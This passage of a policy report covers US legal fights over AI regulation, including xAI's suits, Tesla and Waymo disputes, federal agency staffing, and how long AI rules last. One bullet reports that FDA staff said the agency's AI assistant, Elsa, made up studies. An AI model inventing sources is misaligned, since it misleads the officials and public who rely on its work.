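| Colorado: AI in important decisions | April 9, 2026 | June 30, 2026, then replaced by an act starting January 1, 2027 | Enforcement paused by agreement |
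| Minnesota: ban on "nudification" tools | July 27, 2026 | August 1, 2026 | Injunction refused in September 2026; xAI appealed |

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. xAI challenged the law under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Its Fifth Amendment claim is that California is taking its trade secrets without payment.

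Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'. He also thought the summaries could help people decide whether to trust a model.

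The ruling is a setback for xAI, but as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, the court did not find that the law is constitutional. xAI could return with better evidence, for instance by showing the judge in private what a competitor would learn from a summary.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and told it in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California's answer was due in July, followed by briefs from outside groups, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Lawyers on California's side worry about more than training data. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, they warn that a broad ruling for the company could undermine transparency laws already in force as well as future ones. California's SB 53, which makes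 large developers publish their safety frameworks, would be an obvious target.

The Minnesota law bans tools that add realistic "intimate parts" to a picture of someone, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI waited almost three months after the governor signed it, then asked for an emergency order three days before it took effect. The judge refused the order and later denied an injunction, mainly because of the delay. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge found no irreparable harm, thought the public interest favoured the state "steeply", and did not consider whether xAI's free-speech claim was likely to succeed.

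### Are a model's outputs speech?

xAI argues in the Colorado case that training and tuning a model is expression, like designing a video game or arranging a social media feed, both of which the Supreme Court has treated that way. It also argues that Grok's answers are speech whoever produced them, because the public has a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda by post, although its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights.

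xAI then points out that the 2024 act applied when a model helped to assess job applicants but not when it predicted how proteins fold. It calls this regulation by subject matter. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass. xAI suggests that existing discrimination law is a less restrictive means, and that Colorado could test models for bias itself and publish the results.

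Because of the pause, Colorado has not had to answer. Its best reply is that the act regulated decisions, not speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. An AI score that leads a bank to refuse a loan is easy to see as part of the bank's decision. The reply is weaker for a general chatbot, since the developer might have to change the chatbot's answers to everyone to limit the harm from a few uses.

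Courts have not settled whether those answers are protected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the social media case xAI relies on, Justice Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves its choices to an AI system is still expressing its own view. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's suit over her son's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech.

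xAI's description of Grok does not altogether help. The company presents the model as answering only to evidence and reason, yet calls its choices in building it part of a "viewpoint-driven philosophy". A newspaper could claim both. But the more the answers resemble a neutral calculation, the harder it is to call them xAI's own message, and the more it has to depend on the rights of its users.

Disclosure laws raise the separate question of when a state can make a company speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts apply a lenient test when a state requires purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech. xAI argues that the test covers only statements that correct misleading advertising. A brief supporting California in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argues that commercial speech includes more than sales offers, and that training-data summaries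 qualify. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that companies control nearly all the information about how their models work, so a transparency law gives users more information.

Each side can use the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by another Musk company. The court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because those reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on contested subjects. A statement that a dataset contains copyrighted books is closer to a list of ingredients, so California has the better argument on AB 2013. Colorado's 2024 act was more vulnerable to this argument because it made developers describe how they managed "algorithmic discrimination" as the state defined it.

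### Advice from AI after *Chiles v. Salazar*

The Supreme Court strengthened one part of the companies' argument on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor whose therapy consisted only of talking, had challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The appeals court treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under the most lenient test. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, eight to one.

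Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the ban, when applied to talk therapy, regulated speech and favoured one viewpoint, because it let a counsellor support a minor's gender transition but not help the minor avoid one. The Court sent the case back for stricter review. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that states must be able to regulate medical care even when a professional delivers it in words. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but thought a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question.

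The ruling makes it risky for a state to dictate what advice AI systems give. A law that forbade medical chatbots to recommend a lawful treatment could face strict scrutiny if the chatbots' answers count as speech. *Chiles* leaves open whether they do, because the speaker in that case was a person.

Most state laws on AI advice do not favour a viewpoint, so they raise Kagan's harder question. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI, whatever the AI would tell the patient. After *Chiles*, a company could argue that such therapy is only speech. Illinois could reply that it is deciding who may treat patients, as licensing laws always have. The federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument in 2025, when a nonprofit wanted people without law licences to advise defendants in debt cases. It treated the state's ban on unlicensed legal advice as content-neutral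 and applied intermediate scrutiny. Developers of AI legal tools now have some reason to ask other courts to rule differently.

States have options that are safer from First Amendment challenges. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, forbids operators to present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The act restricts claims about the product rather than the advice itself, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Ordinary malpractice suits are also fairly safe, since the patient or client has to prove that the advice did harm.

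### Tesla and the name Autopilot

California's motor vehicle department, which licenses carmakers and dealers, used its power over misleading claims to bring a case against Tesla in 2022. It accused Tesla of deceiving buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that need constant supervision by a driver. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes for agencies, agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days.

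In December 2025 the department adopted the finding, put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing to avoid losing its licence to sell. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the company.

Tesla sued the department in Los Angeles that month anyway, seeking to overturn the finding that it had deceived buyers. The company argues that nobody could buy or use the systems without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. The penalty is gone, but customers suing Tesla could cite the finding, and it would count against the company in a later case.

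A California court can review this kind of decision without first settling any question about deference or the Constitution. It considers whether the agency held a fair hearing and whether the evidence supports the agency's findings. If the decision affects an established right, the judge reweighs the evidence instead of only checking whether enough of it supports the agency. That test would suit Tesla much better than the one Aurora faced in federal court. But judges mostly use it to protect individuals' professional licences, and they may not extend it to a large company that has kept its licence.

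The warnings are Tesla's best evidence, but the department has a good answer. Buyers see a product's name before its warnings, and "Full Self-Driving" is literally false for a car that needs a driver.

### Waymo and overnight charging in Santa Monica

Cities have less power over driverless cars than states do. In California, state agencies decide where robotaxis may run, so a city that objects to them has to use its ordinary powers over land and noise. Santa Monica used these powers in late 2025, when it ordered Waymo to stop operating at two charging lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Neighbours had complained about lights, vacuum cleaners and the beeping of reversing cars.

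Waymo sued the city in Los Angeles County Superior Court that December, arguing that the lots were not a public nuisance, and the city sued Waymo in return. The court has to consider how loud the lots are, how often they make noise, how many people they disturb, and whether the disturbance outweighs their usefulness. The safety of the driving software is irrelevant.

Other laws give Waymo some support. California tells cities to approve vehicle chargers quickly unless they threaten health or safety, and federal standards require electric cars to make a warning sound at low speed. But neither clearly defeats the city's case, because a site with a valid permit can still become a nuisance, and a limit on the site's hours does not affect car design.

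The limit would still be costly, because a robotaxi fleet has the fewest passengers and the most time to charge at night. If other cities copied it, Waymo's state permits would be of little use in challenging those limits, since the permits authorise driving but not running a charging lot.

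## Whether agencies have the staff to make and defend AI rules

An agency with the legal power to limit an AI system still needs staff to gather evidence, answer objections and defend the rule in court. Few federal officials specialised in AI before 2025, and some of the offices that employ such specialists have since shrunk.

### What a rule needs to survive

Suppose NHTSA wanted to require a new braking test for all driverless vehicles. It would have to do roughly the following:

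1. Identify the statute that authorises the test and show that its reading of it is the best one.
2. Collect technical evidence that the test would improve safety, and publish the evidence with the proposal.
3. Estimate the costs and benefits, which White House officials review for major rules.
4. Read the public comments and answer the important ones.
5. Explain the final choice.
6. Help Justice Department lawyers defend the rule against every challenger.

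An agency can lose in court over one mistake in making a rule. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FDA rule on heating smoked fish because the FDA had not disclosed the science behind the rule or answered a comment that so much heat would make whitefish unsaleable. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend an air pollution plan because the EPA had not adequately answered one concern about what would happen if some states dropped out. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that hardly anyone had raised the concern clearly.

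Agencies also need time to fix rules that courts find flawed. In October 2023 the Fifth Circuit found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not properly answered comments on a share buyback rule or shown the rule's benefits. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix these problems, refused an extension and then cancelled the rule. The SEC employs many economists, so a smaller agency would probably have done no better.

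To show how much effort a rule can take, Caputo cites the EPA's recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles. To change one number, the agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Scientists had studied that pollutant for decades, whereas the evidence on a frontier model can go out of date within months.

The government also has fewer lawyers to defend agency rules. The Justice Department's Federal Programs Branch handles most challenges to federal policies in the trial courts. Between the 2024 election and July 2025, 69 of its roughly 110 lawyers left or said they would leave, according to a count by former colleagues.

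### The center that tests frontier models

The government's main technical team for frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. It cannot make binding rules, but another agency could use its test results as evidence for a rule.

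Published figures for the center's budget vary because they count different things. House members wrote in a 2026 letter that Congress had set aside $10 million for the center out of $55 million for NIST's AI work. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million.

| Annual funding | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress set aside for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year government loan |
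| $20 million | What the AI Security and Innovation Act, a pending bill, would authorise |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the center |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for doing all the work the administration has assigned |
| $100 million | What a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise |

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people before CAISI bought any computing time. NIST has the equivalent of 82 full-time staff for all its AI work, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the administration wants to add 34 positions. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its money, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported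 in July 2026. IFP wants more spending on CAISI, but its $84 million estimate is close to what Britain already spends.

The center's work has grown with the number of models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubted that it could handle the 90-day review window in a draft of the executive order on frontier models, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time. The final order shortened the window to at most 30 days, which lowers that number to about two. The center also assesses Chinese models and has about fifteen other tasks under the president's AI Action Plan.

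The federal center that tests AI systems has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. By November the center's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that White House officials could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

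In June Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had orders to stop publishing its evaluations, and ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. The halt was not complete, since NIST has posted work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance. As the smoked-fish case shows, an agency can rarely base a rule on evidence that it keeps from the public. A company fighting a rule based on unpublished tests would also ask whether the White House had influenced them.

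### Cars, medical software and exports

NHTSA dismissed about 30 of its roughly 800 employees in February 2025. It lost three of its roughly seven specialists in automated vehicles, according to press accounts. Buyouts followed, and by midyear the agency expected to shrink to around 555 people. In 2023, before these cuts, the Transportation Department's inspector general had already found that NHTSA often missed its own deadlines for investigating defects. The remaining staff have to rewrite guidance, revise the design standards, decide on exemptions and read the crash reports that companies file.

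The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 in 2025 and has recently grown by more than 200 a year. Former employees told reporters in early 2026 that a division researching AI in medical imaging had lost about 15 of its 40 scientists, and that the Digital Health Center of Excellence, which works on policy, had lost about a third of its 30 staff. Reviews of new products are better protected from cuts because companies pay fees for them and the FDA commits to deadlines in return. The cuts are therefore more likely to slow the research behind new standards than to stop clearances.

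The staff shortage is harder to judge at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, because more staff will not produce new rules if officials do not want them. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the bureau wants $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. But it had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

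### Slow decisions, private letters and voluntary deals

The FDA lost its rule on laboratory tests, the best-known recent court defeat for an agency over medical technology, because a judge read the word "device" narrowly. More scientists would not have changed that. Staffing matters more when the dispute is about evidence, as in Aurora's suit, where FMCSA had no experiments of its own to rely on.

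Small staffs also slow agencies down, though they are not the whole reason for delays. FMCSA took almost two years to refuse Aurora's first application, but it decided the second in under six months once the agency had new leaders.

An official who cannot wait for a rule can send a letter, as Commerce did over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because such letters do not require it. He said assessing the models' risks was CAISI's job. But according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved, and its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Commerce partly reversed the order after about two and a half weeks of negotiation.

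A letter can be sent quickly, which is an advantage if a model is dangerous, but other developers learn little from it about what they may do. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

Voluntary deals also need few officials. CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, among others, and developers can decline to join the wider review of frontier models. Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out. That pressure makes the deals more effective but less voluntary, and the government avoids having to defend a rule in court. A lack of staff only partly explains the reliance on voluntary deals. President Trump called off the signing of the first version of the review order about three hours before the ceremony, even though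 the review was already voluntary. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that the administration will not go beyond voluntary measures.

### Fines after *Jarkesy*

Agencies also need lawyers to punish companies that break their rules, and the Supreme Court has made this more expensive. Many agencies used to impose fines after a hearing before their own officials, with no jury. In one such case, the SEC fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 after accusing him of misleading investors.

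In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Jarkesy had a right to a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries in "suits at common law", the kinds of case that English courts of law once heard. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the SEC's claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit, and that the fine was meant to punish and deter, a traditional remedy in those courts. Congress may still let agencies decide some matters without a jury, including immigration, customs and public benefits. The Court also left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed the workplace safety agency to fine employers in-house for breaking technical safety rules that had no equivalent in the common law.

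Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that more than 200 statutes let agencies impose fines themselves. A trial takes longer than an in-house case and needs experienced litigators, and the government is more likely to lose. Justice Gorsuch cited a finding that the SEC had won about 90% of its contested in-house cases and 69% of those it took to court.

Lower courts have since disagreed about how far the ruling goes. In 2024 the FCC fined the big mobile phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine in April 2025. Appeals courts in New York and Washington upheld the fines on Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint, reasoning that a company can refuse to pay the FCC and get a jury trial when the Justice Department sues to collect. The Supreme Court took up the conflict in January 2026. Even under the New York and Washington courts' reasoning,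 the government needs trial lawyers whenever a company refuses to pay.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million over calls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice and disguised where they came from. Kramer said in 2025 that he would not pay.

For other AI rules, whether an agency can impose a fine in-house probably depends on the type of violation. A fine for deceiving customers about what a chatbot can do looks like the fine in *Jarkesy*. A fine for skipping a required test of a driverless truck is closer to *Atlas Roofing*. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Atlas Roofing* to uphold an aviation regulator's in-house fine over a leaking shipment of paint. Agencies can probably impose export penalties in-house as well, because those penalties concern foreign commerce.

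An agency can avoid a trial by settling. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving important details out of its reports on the San Francisco crash. NHTSA already had to go to court if a company refused to settle, so *Jarkesy* changed little for it. Agencies that could once threaten companies with an in-house hearing may now have to accept smaller settlements.

### Rules drafted by AI

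Some agencies are trying to make up for missing staff with AI. According to Caputo, they reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Most are unrelated to rulemaking, but two projects involve it.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, had built a tool to identify rules that no statute requires. The team hoped to eliminate about half of the roughly 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread some of the law.

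In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA and FMCSA, planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones, only rules that were "good enough."

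Nothing in the APA forbids this. Judges review the reasons an agency gives, and they normally refuse to investigate how officials arrived at them. A draft that experts check line by line should do as well in court as one they wrote themselves. An unchecked draft could fail in several ways:

- **A misread statute.** Since *Loper Bright*, a mistake by the software gets no deference.
- **Invented evidence.** FDA employees told CNN in 2025 that the agency's own AI assistant, Elsa, had made up studies. A rule that cites a study that does not exist is plainly open to attack as arbitrary.
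- **False reasons.** Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that an agency must give its true reasons and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for a census question as contrived. If software picked a rule for repeal and officials then looked for a justification, a challenger could make the same accusation.
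- **Missed comments.** Software that sorted 700,000 comments with 99% accuracy would misfile 7,000 of them, and in *Ohio v. EPA* one poorly answered concern was enough.

A repeal must pass the same test as a new rule, and the one in *State Farm* failed it. The software could list thousands of rules for repeal in a day, but officials would still have to justify each repeal that somebody challenged.

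Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of every AI system they use in a decision, and that judges defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. He expects this to save effort overall because one audit can support many decisions. But agencies lack the staff to carry out or check the audits.

### Whether outsiders can fill the gap

Outside experts can only partly make up for a small agency staff. The *Loper Bright* majority thought judges could handle technical statutes with help from the parties and outside experts, and that works fairly well when the question is what a statute means. But a judge deciding whether a rule rests on good evidence looks only at the record the agency had, so an expert who appears after the case has started is generally too late.

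Outside experts can contribute earlier, by commenting on a proposal or doing the research. IFP kept its staffing estimate low partly because people outside government can do much of the work on testing models. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one, though the draft would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations.

Companies hold most of the information and often pay for the studies, as Waymo did for the Virginia Tech test of its warning lights, but someone in government still has to judge whether a study is sound. The British institute's work suggests that a moderately larger public team can do this. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of its GPT-5.6 testing and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable testing both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI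 found.

Caputo also expects AI to help judges by letting them ask questions about records too long to read in full. Companies' lawyers will have the same tools, which will make it much easier for them to find unanswered comments or weak studies in an agency's file.

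## How long AI rules made by agencies last

Even an agency with the legal power and staff to make a rule cannot count on it lasting. A court may cancel the rule, but more often a new president, Congress or the agency itself drops it.

### The ways a measure ends

| Route | Steps | Time | Can a later administration bring the measure back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court vacates it | Someone with standing sues and wins | Often one to three years, though an early stay can come within weeks | Yes, if the agency reasoned badly or skipped a step; no, if the court held that the statute does not allow it |
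| The president revokes an executive order | The president signs a new one | A day | Yes, just as fast |
| The agency repeals a rule | Proposal, public comments, final rule with reasons | Often two to three years into a new presidency | Yes, by the same process |
| Congress disapproves a rule | Both houses pass a resolution and the president signs it | Weeks or months, within a fixed window | Not in substantially the same form, unless Congress passes a new law |
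| The agency grants a waiver or exemption | The agency finds that safety will not suffer | Weeks to years | The rule binds the company again when the permission ends |
| The agency stops enforcing it | Officials announce the decision | A day | Yes, and the agency may be able to punish past violations |
| It expires | Nobody renews it | A date fixed in advance | Yes, by reissuing it |
| Federal law overrides a state measure | Congress passes a statute, or a federal agency issues a rule that displaces state law | Usually years | Only if the federal law changes |

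Congress can cancel an agency's rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses and to the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure that the Senate minority cannot block. The count mostly leaves out days when Congress is away, so Congress can still cancel rules from the last months of a presidency when the next president takes office. Congress cancelled 16 rules under the act during the first two years of President Trump's first term. The act is of little use at other times, because a president will normally veto a resolution against his own agency.

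Congress can cancel guidance much later if the agency never sent it to Congress. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance on discrimination in car loans. GAO decided in December 2017 that the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and Congress cancelled it in May 2018, five years after it was published. Congress could cancel old guidance on AI in lending or hiring in the same way.

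Federal law can override a state's rules even if Congress never mentions AI. For example, once NHTSA sets a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not keep a different standard for it. A general override for AI has much less support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI rules from a budget bill.

An agency can also weaken a rule without repealing it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced more time for carmakers to comply with a braking requirement. Commerce eased its chip controls in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

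### Eight lifespans

The table shows the number of days from a measure's signature or publication to its end, or to December 5, 2026, if it is still in force. The FDA's rule on laboratory tests is the clearest example of a recent technology rule that ended in court, though it was not mainly about AI.

| Measure | Start | End | Days | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's AI order | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 448 | A new president revoked it |
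| AI Diffusion Rule on chip and model exports | January 15, 2025 | May 13, 2025, in practice; November 19, 2026, in law | 118; 673 | Commerce stopped enforcing it, then repealed most of it |
| Crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | June 29, 2021 | In force, amended three times | 1,985 | |
| FDA guidance treating software that gives doctors a single recommendation as a device | September 28, 2022 | January 6, 2026 | 1,196 | The FDA relaxed its position |
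| FDA rule on laboratory tests | May 6, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 329 | A court vacated it |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | May 17, 2024 | May 14, 2026 | 727, none of them in effect | The legislature replaced it |
| California's statute on training data | September 28, 2024 | In force | 798, of which 338 in effect | |
| Exclusions for health software in the federal definition of "device" | December 13, 2016 | In force | 3,644 | |

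Three of these measures ended shortly before companies had to comply with their main requirements. Commerce gave up the AI Diffusion Rule two days before its main compliance date, the court cancelled the laboratory rule 36 days before its first deadline, and Colorado replaced its act 47 days before it was due to take effect. Agencies and legislatures delay compliance so that companies can prepare, but the delay also gives opponents time to remove a measure before anyone has built a business around it.

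### President Biden's order

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office. The only duty it created for AI developers was the reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when the order ended.

Some of what agencies had done under the order outlasted its revocation. Three days later, a second Trump order told officials to review those actions and to suspend or rescind any that hindered American leadership in AI. Commerce's testing center, which the Biden administration had set up as the AI Safety Institute within days of Biden's order, continued under new names and with a different emphasis.

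A future president could restore the reporting duty as quickly as Trump removed it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in its analysis of the June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews that the president can still demand information from companies about commercial capabilities that affect national security.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, on terms that varied by country, and to export the weights of the most advanced models. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and would replace it.

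The rule nevertheless remained law. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision Senator Elizabeth Warren requested, GAO noted that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. GAO also decided that Commerce's refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce had argued that its press release only began a process and was not a final decision. GAO answered that the courts' test of finality determines when a company may sue and does not limit what Congress may review.

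The decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot cancel a policy, the Congressional Review Act largely prevents courts from enforcing it, and the president would probably have vetoed a congressional resolution overturning the policy. A competitor or campaign group that wanted enforcement would have had little chance in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts normally cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce.

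Exporters were still taking some risk. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case under the export statute. An unlicensed shipment in June 2025 could therefore lead to a penalty until June 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. Repealing a rule does not normally erase earlier violations. A company could argue that it relied on the press release, and a judge would probably be sympathetic, but the press release offered less protection than a repeal.

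The formal repeal came 668 days after President Trump took office, even though the export statute does not require Commerce to take public comments first. Commerce sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by mid-March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The delay probably came more from deciding on a replacement than from procedure.

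The November rule removed the control on model weights and most of the rest of the previous administration's 2025 framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. It also added limits, including a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and two other countries, and to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Before issuing the rule, the administration had also restricted Anthropic's models through a private letter.

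### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA's crash-reporting order has lasted longer than any other agency measure in the table, although NHTSA could cancel it without a public comment period. NHTSA sent the order to 108 companies in June 2021 and planned to keep it for three years, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). In December 2024, Reuters reported that President-elect Trump's transition team had recommended dropping it. The new administration amended it instead, and under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) it runs until April 2028.

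The order has a firm legal basis, because the vehicle safety statute lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA also finds the reports useful and has used them in many investigations. Before 2021, it received few timely notices of such crashes, and these varied by manufacturer.

NHTSA also loosened its crash-reporting order. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to file monthly reports when nothing has happened, or report a crash involving driver assistance solely because the car was towed. The order now excludes many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a fully automated one. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the remaining work will take all companies together 19,208 hours a year. The agency rejected a request to stop collecting reports on driver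 assistance, so the main duty remains largely intact.

The weak point of NHTSA's crash-reporting order is that its approval to collect information must be renewed. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office. The budget office approved the crash reports for three years in March 2023. NHTSA began the renewal process on March 4, 2026, two days before the approval expired, and in May it was asking for a "reinstatement", the term used when an approval has lapsed. A company that NHTSA tried to fine, at up to $27,874 a day, for not filing a report during that period could use the lapse in its defence. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regular rule, which would be harder to cancel.

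### Courts or politics

Five of the eight measures have ended, most through political decisions rather than lawsuits. A court ended one, the laboratory rule, and the government chose not to appeal. Elected officials or the agencies they control ended the other four.

This evidence is limited. The eight measures are a small, hand-picked group, and lawsuits can also influence politicians, as xAI's suit may have done in Colorado. The first federal measures to end were hard to challenge in court because the export statute bars most claims and President Biden's order mostly gave instructions to agencies. Lawsuits are a bigger threat to ordinary rules that impose costs on a whole industry, as agencies' many defeats over new rules in the months after *Loper Bright* suggest.

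### How the end of *Chevron* cuts both ways

In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court held that under *Chevron*, an agency could replace a court's reading of a statute with its own reasonable one, unless the court had found the statute clear. Since *Loper Bright*, courts decide a statute's best meaning, and an agency cannot later adopt a different one.

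Net neutrality, the policy that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, shows the difference that the end of Chevron deference makes. The FCC can impose it only if broadband is a "telecommunications service" under the communications statute, rather than an "information service". Under Chevron, the agency's reading changed with the presidency, and the appeals court in Washington upheld both versions. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Ohio, struck down the FCC's latest rules, holding that the best reading is "information service". A future FCC that favours net neutrality will need a new statute or a different ruling from the Supreme Court, or at least from another appeals court.

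That decision restricts regulators, but a ruling in an agency's favor would last just as long. If an appeals court held that "artificial" voices in the 1991 telephone statute include AI-generated ones, a later FCC could not loosen the limits on telemarketers by reading the word more narrowly. It would have to use whatever power the statute gives it to make exceptions.

An agency that wants to repeal a rule by arguing that the statute never allowed it must also convince a judge. Even under *Chevron*, the Supreme Court rejected such an argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when the EPA claimed that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases.

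Agencies can still change policy where Congress left the choice to them. If a court finds that a statute gives an agency discretion, it will probably uphold a strict rule, but it will probably also uphold a later administration's looser rule if the agency gives good reasons. Statutory wording that grants discretion therefore best protects a rule in court but does little to stop a new administration from changing it.

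### How often agencies reversed themselves

Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, tested Chief Justice Roberts's complaint that *Chevron* let agencies change their readings of statutes at will. They searched the decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington from 2004 to 2024 and found 96 in which the court called a statute ambiguous and upheld the reading in an agency's rule. Each decision in effect left the agency free to choose another reading. They then followed each rule through its later amendments.

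Agencies reversed the reading in only three of the 96 cases:

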